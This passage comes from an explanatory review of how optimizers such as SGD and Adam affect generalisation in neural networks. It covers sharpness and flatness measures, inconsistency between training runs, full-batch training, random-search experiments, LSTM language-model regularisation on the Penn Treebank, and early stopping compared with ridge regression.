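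This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues' test of more than 40 measures, which favoured sharpness. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites that result as evidence that counterexamples like Dinh and colleagues' are unusual in practice. But Jiang and colleagues compared small networks at equal training loss, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues compared finished networks whose training losses could differ. Andriushchenko and colleagues did repeat their measurements after normalising the networks' scores, which reduces the effect of differences in loss. They also cite a criticism that Jiang and colleagues' protocol can hide cases in which a measure fails.

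Theory gives no general rule linking flatness to generalisation either. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three situations in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness guarantees generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks fail on new data, and algorithms that minimise sharpness find networks that fail too. In the third, some of the flattest networks fail but the algorithms still find ones that generalise, so the algorithms must do more than reduce sharpness. A small change of architecture can remove the guarantee. For one simple problem, every flattest network generalises if the first layer has no bias terms, but with bias terms some flattest networks get every unseen example wrong.

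Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, show that the amount of data matters too. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then measured all of them on the loss surface of a small subset. They moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could move before the training loss passed 0.1. Networks trained on more data lay in smaller low-loss regions and had much better test accuracy than those trained only on the small subset.

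Networks that also had to fit wrongly labelled images lay in even smaller regions than ordinarily trained networks and generalised badly. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied only the batch size, larger regions were associated with higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues would expect. Flatness may therefore help rank networks from similar training runs, but it isn't a general measure of how well a network will predict.

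### Comparing separately trained networks

Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, propose a different predictor. They train the same architecture several times on the same data, changing only random elements such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. They then measure how much the networks' predicted probabilities differ on new inputs, which need no labels. For predictions p and q on one input, the difference is

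Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

summed over the possible labels y. They call its average *inconsistency*. It isn't quite the same as *disagreement*, the share of inputs on which two networks choose different labels. If one network gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both choose the same label, but the formula gives 0.23.

Earlier studies had found that disagreement between networks with zero training error roughly equaled their test error. In Johnson and Zhang's experiments, which included networks that didn't fit their training data perfectly, disagreement was close to test error on only one of three datasets.

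They compared inconsistency with two measures of sharpness in ten combinations of network, dataset and training method, including image classifiers and language transformers. Within each combination, they left out one network at a time, fitted a straight line from each measure to the generalisation gap of the remaining networks, and used the line to predict the gap of the network left out. An error near 1 means the measure is almost useless for predicting the gap.

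| Measure | Prediction error across the ten cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Rise in loss on each example when the weights move in the worst direction | 0.21 to 0.98 |
| Largest curvature of the training loss | 0.50 to 1.00 |

Inconsistency did better than both sharpness measures in every case, but when Johnson and Zhang gave those measures extra labelled data, one or both beat it in two cases. They also trained pairs of networks with a penalty for differing from each other. The penalty reduced the generalisation gap, in several cases by more than a method that reduces sharpness directly, although sharpness remained relatively high.

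These comparisons used only 16 to 20 networks each, and the networks' training losses could differ. Inconsistency predicts the generalization gap only if there is little randomness at the end of training, as when the learning rate falls towards zero. With a high constant learning rate, the last few batches move the weights enough to increase inconsistency without widening the gap by the same amount.

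Inconsistency can't detect a bias that every run shares. In Wilson and colleagues' four-example problem, repeated runs of an adaptive method produce the same weights, so inconsistency is zero even though the model mislabels every new negative example. Johnson and Zhang warn that their theory may not be useful for training without randomness. Low inconsistency is therefore better evidence about a random training procedure than about the optimizer's implicit bias.

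### Training without gradient noise

If batch noise is necessary for good generalisation, full-batch training should do worse however carefully one tunes it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. They started from an SGD recipe and changed it in stages.

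| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same recipe | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a new schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Adding gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Adding a gradient penalty and doubling the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Computing the penalty on blocks of 32 images, not 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

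Training for longer closed more than half of the original gap. Gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit, kept the long runs stable. With clipping, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its test error was still about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. This remaining gap suggests that small batches do more than help lower the training loss.

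The gradient penalty closed most of the remaining gap. Geiping and colleagues divided the training images into fixed blocks and added a term to the loss:

L(θ) + (η/4) × average of ‖g_B‖²

Here g_B is the gradient on block B. Earlier theoretical work had found that small-batch SGD approximately minimises this modified loss, even though nobody adds the extra term. If g is the gradient on the full dataset, the average can be split into two parts:

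average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + average of ‖g_B − g‖²

The last part is the variance of the batch gradients. The penalty therefore favours weights at which the blocks have similar gradients, and it adds no randomness. Gradients vary more between smaller blocks, so the penalty is stronger, which may explain why blocks of 32 worked slightly better than blocks of 128.

Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), as expected if SGD already has this bias. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient did not work as a substitute. With the original recipe, one kind of noise lowered accuracy to 61% and another raised it only to 79%.

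These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. Geiping and colleagues removed that source of randomness too by making ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and keeping them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, while SGD on the same copies reached 95.20%.

Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. But the result supports the idea that small-batch SGD has a useful bias, since full-batch training needed an explicit penalty to match it. Flatness may also play a part, because the loss surface around the final weights was flatter after clipping and the penalty. The method worked on several other image networks, but all the experiments used CIFAR-10. Full-batch training also took ten times as many passes through the data as SGD.

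### Finding networks by random search

The *volume hypothesis* is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more of weight space than those that generalise badly. Liu and colleagues' experiments showed that bad solutions exist, but under this hypothesis an optimizer would rarely reach them by chance. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* offers some support. A convolutional network generalised far better than a linear model with all 13 training methods tested, including two that used no gradients, although results varied between methods.

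In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) went further and replaced the optimizer with "guess and check", which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. According to their slides, they used a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and weights between −1 and 1. They normalised each layer's weights before measuring the loss and compared networks with similar losses. Test accuracy was similar for guessing and SGD.

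Guessing weights at random soon becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network labelled each image by coin toss, it would fit 32 images about once in 4.3 billion tries. For larger datasets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches. The networks these found also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the searches improve the weights step by step, so they don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

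Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the comparison. When the initial weights are between −1 and 1, the network's scores are so large that the loss and its gradients almost vanish as soon as SGD classifies the training images correctly, so training stops with small margins. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same.

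Networks properly trained with SGD reached much lower normalised losses than networks found by guessing, so the two groups' losses hardly overlapped. To compare the groups at similar losses, Peleg and Hein also looked at SGD networks after a single epoch, and these still had higher test accuracy than the guessed networks. Running SGD on guessed networks usually improved their test accuracy, even though they already fitted every training image.

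Widening the networks improved SGD but not guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to SGD's bias. Adding layers made guessing worse and either hurt SGD or had no effect on it, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. These experiments all used at most a few dozen training images, and the effect of depth may change with more data.

More data seems to narrow SGD's advantage. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They worked out how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to be corrected to visit all combinations equally often. From these counts, they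 found the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

They did this with 30, 300 and 600 training images, and the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study of larger datasets, in which typical low-loss networks often generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. But 600 images is a small dataset, and networks with only two possible values per weight may behave differently from ordinary ones.

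There is also a theoretical reason to expect random solutions to improve with data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, and suppose that a smaller network of width w and depth d can already explain the data. The large network has roughly W²D weights. To make it behave like the small one, it is enough to restrict about wWD of them, because the rest can vary almost freely if the network ignores their units. If each restricted weight must fall within a fraction 1/q of its allowed range, good solutions occupy at least about

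q^(−wWD)

of weight space. A network with an error rate of t, by contrast, fits n independent examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). Networks with that error rate or higher therefore become rare among those that fit the data once tn is well above wWD log q. A random solution should then have an error rate of at most about

wWD log q / n

Madhow and Wang prove a bound of this form for weights drawn uniformly from a fixed range, with log q growing roughly in proportion to d. They also extend it to data with some wrong labels. If w = 10, W = 100 and D = 10, for example, wWD is 10,000, while the network has about 100,000 weights. The logarithm and the constants can raise the required number of examples far above 10,000, so the theorem is more useful for explaining how random solutions can generalise than for predicting the accuracy of a practical network.

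### Separating these views from implicit bias

The explanations overlap. If small-batch noise favours particular solutions, that is itself an implicit bias of SGD, and a bias towards large margins could also lead to flat regions. The following experiments would help to separate them:

- **Noise:** Train the same network with two optimizers, using the full dataset at every step, and stop both at the same training loss. If their test errors still differ, batch noise can't be the cause. Wilson and colleagues' artificial problem already gives this result for linear models.
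- **Flatness:** Compare optimizers at equal training loss and equal adaptive sharpness. A remaining difference in test error would have to come from something that this measure of sharpness misses. Changing sharpness while holding the optimizer and training loss fixed would test whether flatness has an effect of its own.
- **Volume:** Compare each optimizer with random networks at the same normalised loss. If SGD, Adam and Muon all matched the random networks, there would be little left for implicit bias to explain. Peleg and Hein's results count against this for SGD on very small datasets.

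The volume test also depends on the distribution used to draw the random weights, since changing it can change which solutions are common. A match on average would not rule out small differences between optimizers. The volume hypothesis could explain why SGD and RMSProp both classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly in Wilson and colleagues' experiment and still leave the 2-point difference between them unexplained.

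## What overfitting in LSTM language models shows

Three of the four experiments in which Wilson and colleagues found SGD better than adaptive methods used LSTMs, and two of those three trained language models. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs for language modelling, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still bear on the dispute because researchers varied both the optimizer and the regularisation (dropout, weight decay and other measures against overfitting), often on the same small corpus, so we can compare the sizes of the two effects.

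That corpus is the Penn Treebank. Its usual version for language modelling has 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

### Dropout and network size

In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) trained two-layer LSTMs of three sizes on this corpus. Their best network without regularisation had only 200 units per layer because larger ones overfitted, but dropout allowed them to use much larger networks.

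| Units per layer | Weights | Dropout | Epochs | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.7 million | none | 13 | 114.5 |
| 650 | 20 million | 50% | 39 | 82.7 |
| 1,500 | 66 million | 65% | 55 | 78.4 |

The difference in loss between two models, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities. The largest network's test loss is 0.38 nats per word lower than the smallest one's, from ln(114.5/78.4). The networks differ in both dropout and size, so this difference combines the effects of both.

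Earlier attempts to use dropout in LSTMs had mostly failed. An LSTM passes information upwards from layer to layer and forwards from word to word. Dropout on the forward connections adds new noise at every word, which makes it hard for the network to retain information for long. Zaremba and colleagues applied dropout only to the upward connections. In a two-layer network, information then passes through dropout three times between input and output, however many words separate them.

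Zaremba and colleagues didn't report training perplexities, but others have reported them for later versions of these networks. TensorFlow's tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks* includes code for a small, a medium and a large LSTM on the Penn Treebank. According to *language model ptb*, a guide to similar code, the small network reached a perplexity of 38.0 on the training set and 115.9 on the test set, while the large one reached 37.9 and 78.3. Their training losses differ by 0.003 nats and their test losses by 0.39.

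With dropout off, the large network probably has a lower training loss than the small one, even though their reported training losses look equal and their test losses differ. The reported training figures probably come from running averages logged with dropout on, which switches off 65% of the large network's units at random and makes its predictions worse than those of the full network.

Averaging the predictions of ten unregularised LSTMs gave a test perplexity of 80.0, which is 0.36 nats better than one alone and almost as good as a single large network with dropout. Averaging ten of those large networks gained only 0.12 nats. Much of the unregularised networks' extra loss therefore came from errors that differed from run to run and partly cancelled in the average. This agrees with Johnson and Zhang's finding that networks whose predictions vary more between runs tend to have larger generalisation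 gaps.

Zaremba and colleagues reported both training and validation accuracy for a speech-recognition network that labelled short slices of Icelandic speech. Dropout lowered its training accuracy from 71.6% to 69.4%, which they attribute to the noise dropout adds during training, and raised its validation accuracy from 68.9% to 70.5%. An experimenter choosing by training accuracy would have picked the network without dropout, which did worse on the validation data.

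### A much larger corpus

Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, used the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has about 800 million words, nearly a thousand times as many as the Penn Treebank. They argued that overfitting was the main feature of the Penn Treebank task but not the main limitation of language modelling in general, and that many ideas that work on small datasets fail on larger ones.

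Dropout still helped a one-layer LSTM with 8,192 units, whose test perplexity was 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with 50% dropout, a gain of 0.16 nats. This comparison isolates the effect of dropout better than Zaremba and colleagues' does, because the two networks were the same size.

Even a fairly small network, with 2,048 units, could overfit this corpus if trained long enough, and its held-out results eventually got worse. With dropout, Jozefowicz and colleagues no longer needed early stopping. They still reported overfitting, meaning that training perplexity could be as much as 6 points below test perplexity. At a test perplexity of 30, that gap is about 0.22 nats. Dropout therefore left a generalisation gap but largely prevented the later rise in held-out loss that makes early stopping necessary.

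They trained all these networks with AdaGrad, an adaptive method, and lowered the best published perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. They did not try SGD, so we can't use the result to rank the two optimizers. It does show that changing the regularisation can correct overfitting while keeping the same adaptive optimizer.

Rare words contributed to the gap. When Jozefowicz and colleagues cut the vocabulary from about 793,000 words to the 100,000 most frequent, the difference between training and test perplexity shrank. They suggest that the full model gave too much capacity to rare words. A rare word resembles the private features in Wilson and colleagues' artificial problem, because it appears in few training examples and AdaGrad takes relatively large steps for it. But without a matching SGD run, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the optimizer.

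### Dropping recurrent weights

By 2017, researchers had lowered the record perplexity on Penn Treebank to the low 60s, partly by using more complicated networks. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, went back to a standard three-layer LSTM with 24 million weights and changed how they regularised and trained it. Their model, AWD-LSTM, reached a test perplexity of 57.3.

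The "WD" stands for "weight-dropped". At each word, every gate of an LSTM computes

σ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the layer's current input, hₜ₋₁ is its output at the previous word, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The matrix U carries information forward in time, along the connections that Zaremba and colleagues had left without dropout. Merity and colleagues set a random half of the entries of U to zero.

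They drew the zeros once for each training sequence and kept them fixed until the network had processed the whole sequence and computed the gradient, so the network uses the same thinned matrix at every word. Because the method drops weights rather than units, the LSTM itself needs no modification and fast ready-made implementations still work.

### Averaging weights when validation stalls

The "A" in AWD-LSTM stands for averaged SGD. Merity and colleagues started from SGD because earlier work had found that SGD without momentum outperformed SGD with momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam on word-level language models. They also cited Wilson and colleagues.

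SGD with a constant learning rate does not settle at one point. Near a minimum, the noise in the gradients keeps moving the weights around it. Averaged SGD takes the same steps but returns the mean of the weights from some step T onwards. If T is too early, the mean includes poor weights from the start of training. If T is too late, training needs many more steps. NT-ASGD (non-monotonically triggered averaged SGD) chooses T automatically:

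1. Take ordinary SGD steps with a constant learning rate.
2. After each epoch, measure perplexity on the validation set and record it.
3. From the seventh measurement on, compare the new perplexity with the lowest of the previous five.
4. If the new one is higher, set T to the current step. This decision is final.
5. Continue with the same SGD steps to the end of training, at step K, and return (w_T + … + w_K) / (K − T + 1).

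Merity and colleagues describe a cautious trigger that waits until validation perplexity has failed to improve several times, but the condition in their printed algorithm is easier to meet. If the last five perplexities were 66, 64, 63, 62.4 and 62.0, a single new value of 62.1 would start the averaging.

Early stopping would end the run at such a signal, but NT-ASGD continues for a fixed total of 750 epochs. Merity and colleagues then fine-tuned the model. They restarted training from the resulting weights, averaged the weights from the first step onward, and stopped when the validation condition was met.

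Training used a learning rate of 30, which is very large by the standards of image networks. But it also clipped gradients to a norm of 0.25, which limited a typical step to a length of about 7.5.

### What the ablations measure

Merity and colleagues removed one component at a time to find out how much each contributed. The table gives test perplexities and, in brackets, the increase in test loss in nats. WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network.

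| Version | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Without fine-tuning | 58.8 (0.03) | 66.0 (0.00) |
| Without penalties on the units' outputs | 60.3 (0.05) | 70.1 (0.06) |
| Without weight decay | 61.0 (0.06) | 68.7 (0.04) |
| Without dropout on whole words | 62.7 (0.09) | 68.1 (0.03) |
| **Without NT-ASGD** | **63.7 (0.11)** | **69.7 (0.06)** |
| With embeddings as large as the hidden layer | 65.6 (0.14) | 70.7 (0.07) |
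| **Without recurrent weight dropout** | **68.9 (0.18)** | **74.9 (0.13)** |

In the version without NT-ASGD, the same trigger halves SGD's learning rate instead of starting the averaging. This therefore compares two ways of reducing SGD's noise late in training, and averaging was better by 0.11 nats on the Penn Treebank. On both corpora, recurrent weight dropout made the largest difference, and averaging mattered more than weight decay.

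The increases can't be summed, because the components overlap. Merity and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error for the full model, so retuning a reduced version might recover some of the performance it lost. They acknowledge that stronger regularisation might help the version with larger embeddings, which has 43 million weights on the Penn Treebank instead of 24 million.

The table also omits training perplexities, so a test loss that is 0.11 nats lower could come from a better fit to the training text, a smaller gap between training and test loss, or both. The version without recurrent dropout very probably has a larger gap, since dropout makes the training text harder to fit. We can't assume that the version without averaging has a larger gap too.

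Consider a single weight w with training loss ½a(w − w\*)², where w\* is the best value. Suppose SGD's noise keeps w moving around w\* with variance s². The average excess training loss is then ½as². The mean of m independent positions has variance s²/m, so its excess loss is only

½as²/m

With 100 independent positions, averaging removes 99% of the excess training loss. If the test loss has the same curve, it falls by the same amount and the generalisation gap doesn't change. Successive SGD positions are not independent, so averaging still reduces the loss in a real run but needs many more than 100 steps to give this benefit. On this account, NT-ASGD is just a better way to finish minimising the training loss.

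Later results suggest that how well each optimizer fits the training text matters here. *Lookahead Optimizer* (2019) compared several optimizers in the AWD-LSTM setup. Tuned Adam had a lower test perplexity than plain SGD, and SGD with weight averaging had a lower one still. *Language Modeling on Penn Treebank (train)*, a page on the benchmark site Wizwand, lists the paper's training perplexities as 43.6 for SGD and 33.5 for Adam. Plain SGD therefore fitted the training text 0.26 nats worse than Adam, so its higher test perplexity is not evidence that it generalises worse.

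Lookahead keeps a second set of weights that follows the optimizer's weights more slowly, which smooths the path, similar to averaging. Adding it to SGD lowered training perplexity from 43.6 to 35.0. Lookahead differs from NT-ASGD, but the result shows that smoothing SGD's path can greatly improve the fit to the training text.

### Nearly the same result with a form of Adam

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an adaptive method to reach almost the same perplexity as AWD-LSTM, which Merity and colleagues were developing at the same time. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, they tested whether newer recurrent networks were better than LSTMs or had only received more tuning. They gave every architecture the same number of weights and used an automatic search to tune its learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the share of weights in the embeddings. With this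 tuning, the LSTM did better than the newer designs on the Penn Treebank.

Their best LSTM had four layers and 24 million weights and reached a test perplexity of 58.3. On WikiText-2, their best LSTMs reached 65.9, compared with 65.8 for AWD-LSTM. They trained with Adam but set β₁ to 0, which removes the running average of gradients and makes the method almost the same as RMSProp without momentum. They divided the learning rate by ten whenever validation perplexity did not improve for 30 checks in a row. They also used early stopping, keeping the weights with the best validation perplexity.

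Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different random starts to estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance. They concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is statistically robust for models trained this way. The gap between 58.3 and 57.3 just meets that threshold, and the gap on WikiText-2 is far below it.

This result is better evidence for adaptive methods than the CIFAR-10 tie that Choi and colleagues obtained by raising Adam's ε above a million. Melis and colleagues used an ε of 10⁻⁹, so Adam's scaling of each weight's step was fully active. An adaptive method can therefore match averaged SGD on a small corpus where overfitting is severe.

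This doesn't show that the two optimizers are equally good, because the networks differed in depth, gates and the connections between layers. Melis and colleagues also tuned much more thoroughly, with about 1,500 trials for a model like their best one. Most settings fairly close to the best ones gave perplexities within 3.0 of the best value, but results worsened quickly further away. That 3.0 is about half the increase in perplexity when Merity and colleagues removed NT-ASGD, so imperfect tuning could easily hide or exaggerate an optimizer's effect.

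Melis and colleagues estimated that a simple grid with five values for each of six settings would have needed nearly 8,000 trials to get within 3.0 of the best perplexity. The correct number is 5⁶, or 15,625, which strengthens their case for an automatic search.

Regularising the recurrent connections helped both teams, one of which trained with averaged SGD and the other with a form of Adam. When Melis and colleagues removed a form of dropout that acts on the LSTM's recurrent state, the perplexity of their best network rose from 58.3 to 64.5, a 0.10-nat increase in loss.

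The gains from regularisation and tuning were also large compared with the difference between the optimizers. Zaremba and colleagues' network, with 66 million weights, had reached a perplexity of 78.4. Melis and colleagues' one-layer LSTM reached 59.6 with 10 million weights. That is an improvement of 0.27 nats, compared with a difference of 0.02 nats between the two best LSTMs. Changing the architecture later brought a further gain. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a page that tracks published results, lists a perplexity of 54.5 for Transformer-XL, an early transformer language model with 24 million weights.

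### The dispute over *War and Peace*

Wilson and colleagues compared optimizers on an LSTM that predicts the text of *War and Peace* one character at a time. They trained a two-layer network for 200 epochs and tuned the learning rate and its schedule for each optimizer. SGD had the lowest test loss, 1.212 nats per character (a perplexity of about 3.4). RMSProp was close behind, which they took as confirmation that adaptive methods can find solutions that generalise well. AdaGrad improved quickly at first but then stopped improving.

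With some learning-rate settings, RMSProp reached a lower training loss than SGD, but its test results then became erratic and its test error rose above Adam's. Wilson and colleagues count such cases as evidence against adaptive methods.

But ordinary overfitting can also produce a lower training loss with a worse test result. RMSProp may have fitted the training text more closely, and SGD might have overfitted in the same way at that training loss. To rule this out, one would have to compare the two optimizers' test losses at equal training loss, but Wilson and colleagues compared the best results within a fixed number of epochs.

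Schneider and colleagues included a similar task in their suite, using a network with two layers of 128 units each. They tried 36 learning rates for each optimizer, kept the other settings fixed, and repeated the best run ten times. SGD predicted 62.07% of the test characters correctly, momentum 61.30% and Adam 61.23%.

Choi and colleagues reran this version of the task, not Wilson and colleagues' original. When they tuned only a constant learning rate, SGD was again slightly ahead, though by less than Schneider and colleagues had found. When they also tuned the learning-rate schedule and all the optimizers' other settings, the order reversed, with Adam first, momentum second and SGD last, as their inclusion argument predicts.

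They allowed 10 trials when tuning only the learning rate and 100 when tuning everything. The larger number probably didn't cause the reversal, because test performance in the full search had mostly levelled off after eight trials. The choice of settings to tune mattered more. Schneider and colleagues, for example, had fixed momentum's γ at 0.99, which makes steps up to 100 times as long as SGD's when the gradient is constant.

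However, Adam's first place is weak evidence about the effect of adaptive scaling. In Choi and colleagues' final search, Adam's ε ranged from 1 to 10,000, so unless the gradients were unusually large, Adam behaved almost like momentum. Its lead over actual momentum may come partly from differences between the searches. For instance, Adam's learning rate always fell to a thousandth of its initial value, while the momentum search tried four different fractions of the initial value.

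The rerun therefore overturns the ranking in Schneider and colleagues' benchmark. It doesn't directly refute Wilson and colleagues' result, because Choi and colleagues used a different setup and measured the share of wrongly predicted characters, while Wilson and colleagues measured test loss. Neither team compared the optimizers at equal training loss.

### A parser that Adam fitted well

In Wilson and colleagues' language experiments, training and validation results differ most clearly for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parser treats this task as language modelling and writes a sentence and its structure as one sequence. For example, "dogs bark" might be written as "(S (NP dogs) (VP bark))", where S marks the sentence, NP the noun phrase and VP the verb phrase. An LSTM learns to predict such sequences. To parse a new sentence, another program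 proposes several structures, and the LSTM scores them.

Wilson and colleagues trained a three-layer LSTM on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank for 100 epochs. They compared perplexities rather than parsing accuracy because accuracy also depends on the program that proposes the structures. For every optimizer, they multiplied the learning rate by 0.9 after each epoch that didn't improve on the best validation result. SGD had the lowest validation perplexity, followed closely by SGD with momentum. Adam was among the best optimizers on the training data but had the highest validation perplexity.

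Of Wilson and colleagues' two language-modelling experiments, this one gives the stronger support to the view that Adam generalises worse. Adam had fitted the data well, so insufficient training can't explain the result. Wilson and colleagues chose the settings for this task by validation performance, so the result also can't be a side effect of choosing them by training loss, as the CIFAR-10 result might be.

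But Wilson and colleagues used the same regularisation for every optimizer. To save computation, they reduced the original parser's 1,500 units per layer to 500 and its 70% dropout to 50%. If Adam fits the training sentences more closely in 100 epochs, it may need more dropout than SGD. Its high validation perplexity would then reflect a poor match between the optimizer and the regularisation, and more dropout might remove it. Wilson and colleagues also left Adam's ε at its default, and Choi and colleagues did not include the parser in their reruns.

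A more conclusive experiment would tune dropout and weight decay separately for each optimizer and measure training perplexity with dropout switched off. If Adam still had higher validation perplexity than SGD at the same training perplexity, a difference in fit or poorly matched regularisation would be unlikely to explain the gap, and implicit bias would be a much stronger candidate.

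## How early stopping limits overfitting, and why its effect depends on the optimizer

Early stopping selects which training step's weights to keep but, unlike dropout and weight decay, doesn't change the steps themselves. Which patterns in the data those weights capture depends on the order in which the optimizer fits them. Two optimizers stopped at the same training loss can therefore differ in test error, even if both would eventually reach the same solution.

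### The stopping rule and its bias

At regular intervals, often after each epoch, the training program measures performance on the validation set and saves the weights if the result is the best so far. When a fixed number of checks in a row, called the *patience*, produce no new best, the program stops training and restores the saved weights. Suppose the validation losses are 0.50, 0.45, 0.43, 0.44, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45. With a patience of one, training stops at the fourth check and the program restores the weights from the third. With a patience of three, training stops at the eighth check and the program restores the weights from the fifth.

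A low patience risks stopping at a random bump, while a high one uses more computing time. Stephenson and Lee (2021) write in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* that practitioners typically wait only a fairly small number of epochs before stopping.

The best validation result is too optimistic as an estimate of performance on new data, because early stopping selects the lowest measured error, which is partly low by chance. If a network's true error is 10% at each of 20 checks, its measured error on 5,000 validation images has a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points. If the 20 measurements were independent, the lowest would on average be about 9.2%, or 0.8 points too low. The actual bias is usually smaller, because successive checks use the same images and the network mostly repeats its mistakes. The bias grows when a researcher also uses the validation set to choose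 among many learning rates.

Comparing optimizers by their best validation results, without a separate test set, slightly favours the one that was validated more often or had a noisier validation curve, because it had more chances of a lucky result.

### Which directions training fits first

The effect of stopping is easiest to calculate for least squares. We can rotate the weights of a linear model so that its training loss splits into separate directions. Along a direction with curvature λ, the loss above its minimum is

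½λ(w − ŵ)²

where ŵ is the least-squares fit. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weight changes at the rate

dw/dt = −λ(w − ŵ)

The distance to ŵ shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, which means it decays exponentially. Starting from w = 0,

w(t) = (1 − e^(−λt)) ŵ

By time t, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a direction with curvature λ. Gradient descent with a small learning rate η reaches about the same fit after t/η steps. A direction with curvature 1 is half fitted at t = 0.69, and one with curvature 0.01 only at t = 69.

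To see why this can limit overfitting, suppose the true weight in a direction is β and the n training targets contain noise of variance σ². If new inputs have the same curvatures as the training inputs, the expected test loss from this direction, above the lowest possible, is

½[λβ²e^(−2λt) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−λt))²]

The first term comes from signal that the model hasn't fitted yet, and the second from noise that it has. Fully fitting a direction removes a loss of ½λβ² and adds a loss of ½σ²/n. The added loss is the same in every direction, but the loss removed is proportional to the curvature λ. When the true weights have similar sizes in all directions, the directions that gradient flow fits last are therefore the ones where fitting helps least.

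### The comparison with ridge regression

Ridge regression limits overfitting with an explicit penalty. It adds ½μw² to the loss in each direction, and its solution is

w = ŵ λ/(λ + μ)

Ridge regression with penalty μ also shrinks the solution most along low-curvature directions. Setting μ = 1/t makes it similar, though not identical, to gradient flow stopped at time t. Along a direction with curvature λ, gradient flow has fitted 9.5% of the solution and ridge 9.1% when λt is 0.1. The figures are 63% and 50% when λt is 1, and almost 100% and 91% when λt is 10.

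*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, at every time t, the expected squared distance between gradient flow's weights and the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with μ = 1/t, whatever the inputs and the true weights. The factor comes from the fractions above, because gradient flow never fits more than 1.2985 times as much of a direction as ridge does, and 1.2985² is about 1.69. For predictions on new inputs, the paper proves the same bound only on average over true weights with no preferred direction.

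Gradient flow stopped at the best time has an average error between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression with the best penalty. The ratio can't be below 1 because a well-chosen ridge penalty is optimal for true weights of this kind. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, gradient flow's lowest error was only 1.0036 times ridge's.

Ali and colleagues also show that gradient flow stopped at time t is the exact solution of a penalised problem, in which the strength of the penalty depends on the curvature:

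μ(λ) = λ / (e^(λt) − 1)

At t = 10, the penalty is about 0.095 for a direction with curvature 0.01 but only 0.00005 for one with curvature 1. Early stopping therefore penalizes the directions that gradient flow has not had time to fit. An optimizer that scales its steps differently changes how fast it fits each direction, so stopping it early amounts to a different penalty.

### Stopping three optimizers at the same training loss

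Suppose a model has two weights, and the training loss has curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The least-squares fit is (1, 5), but the true weights are (1, 0), so the second fitted weight is entirely noise. Training starts from (0, 0), where the training loss is 0.625 above its minimum.

At t = 10, gradient flow has fitted almost all of the first weight and 9.5% of the second, so the weights are (1.00, 0.48). The excess training loss (the amount above the minimum) is ½ × 0.01 × 4.52² = 0.102.

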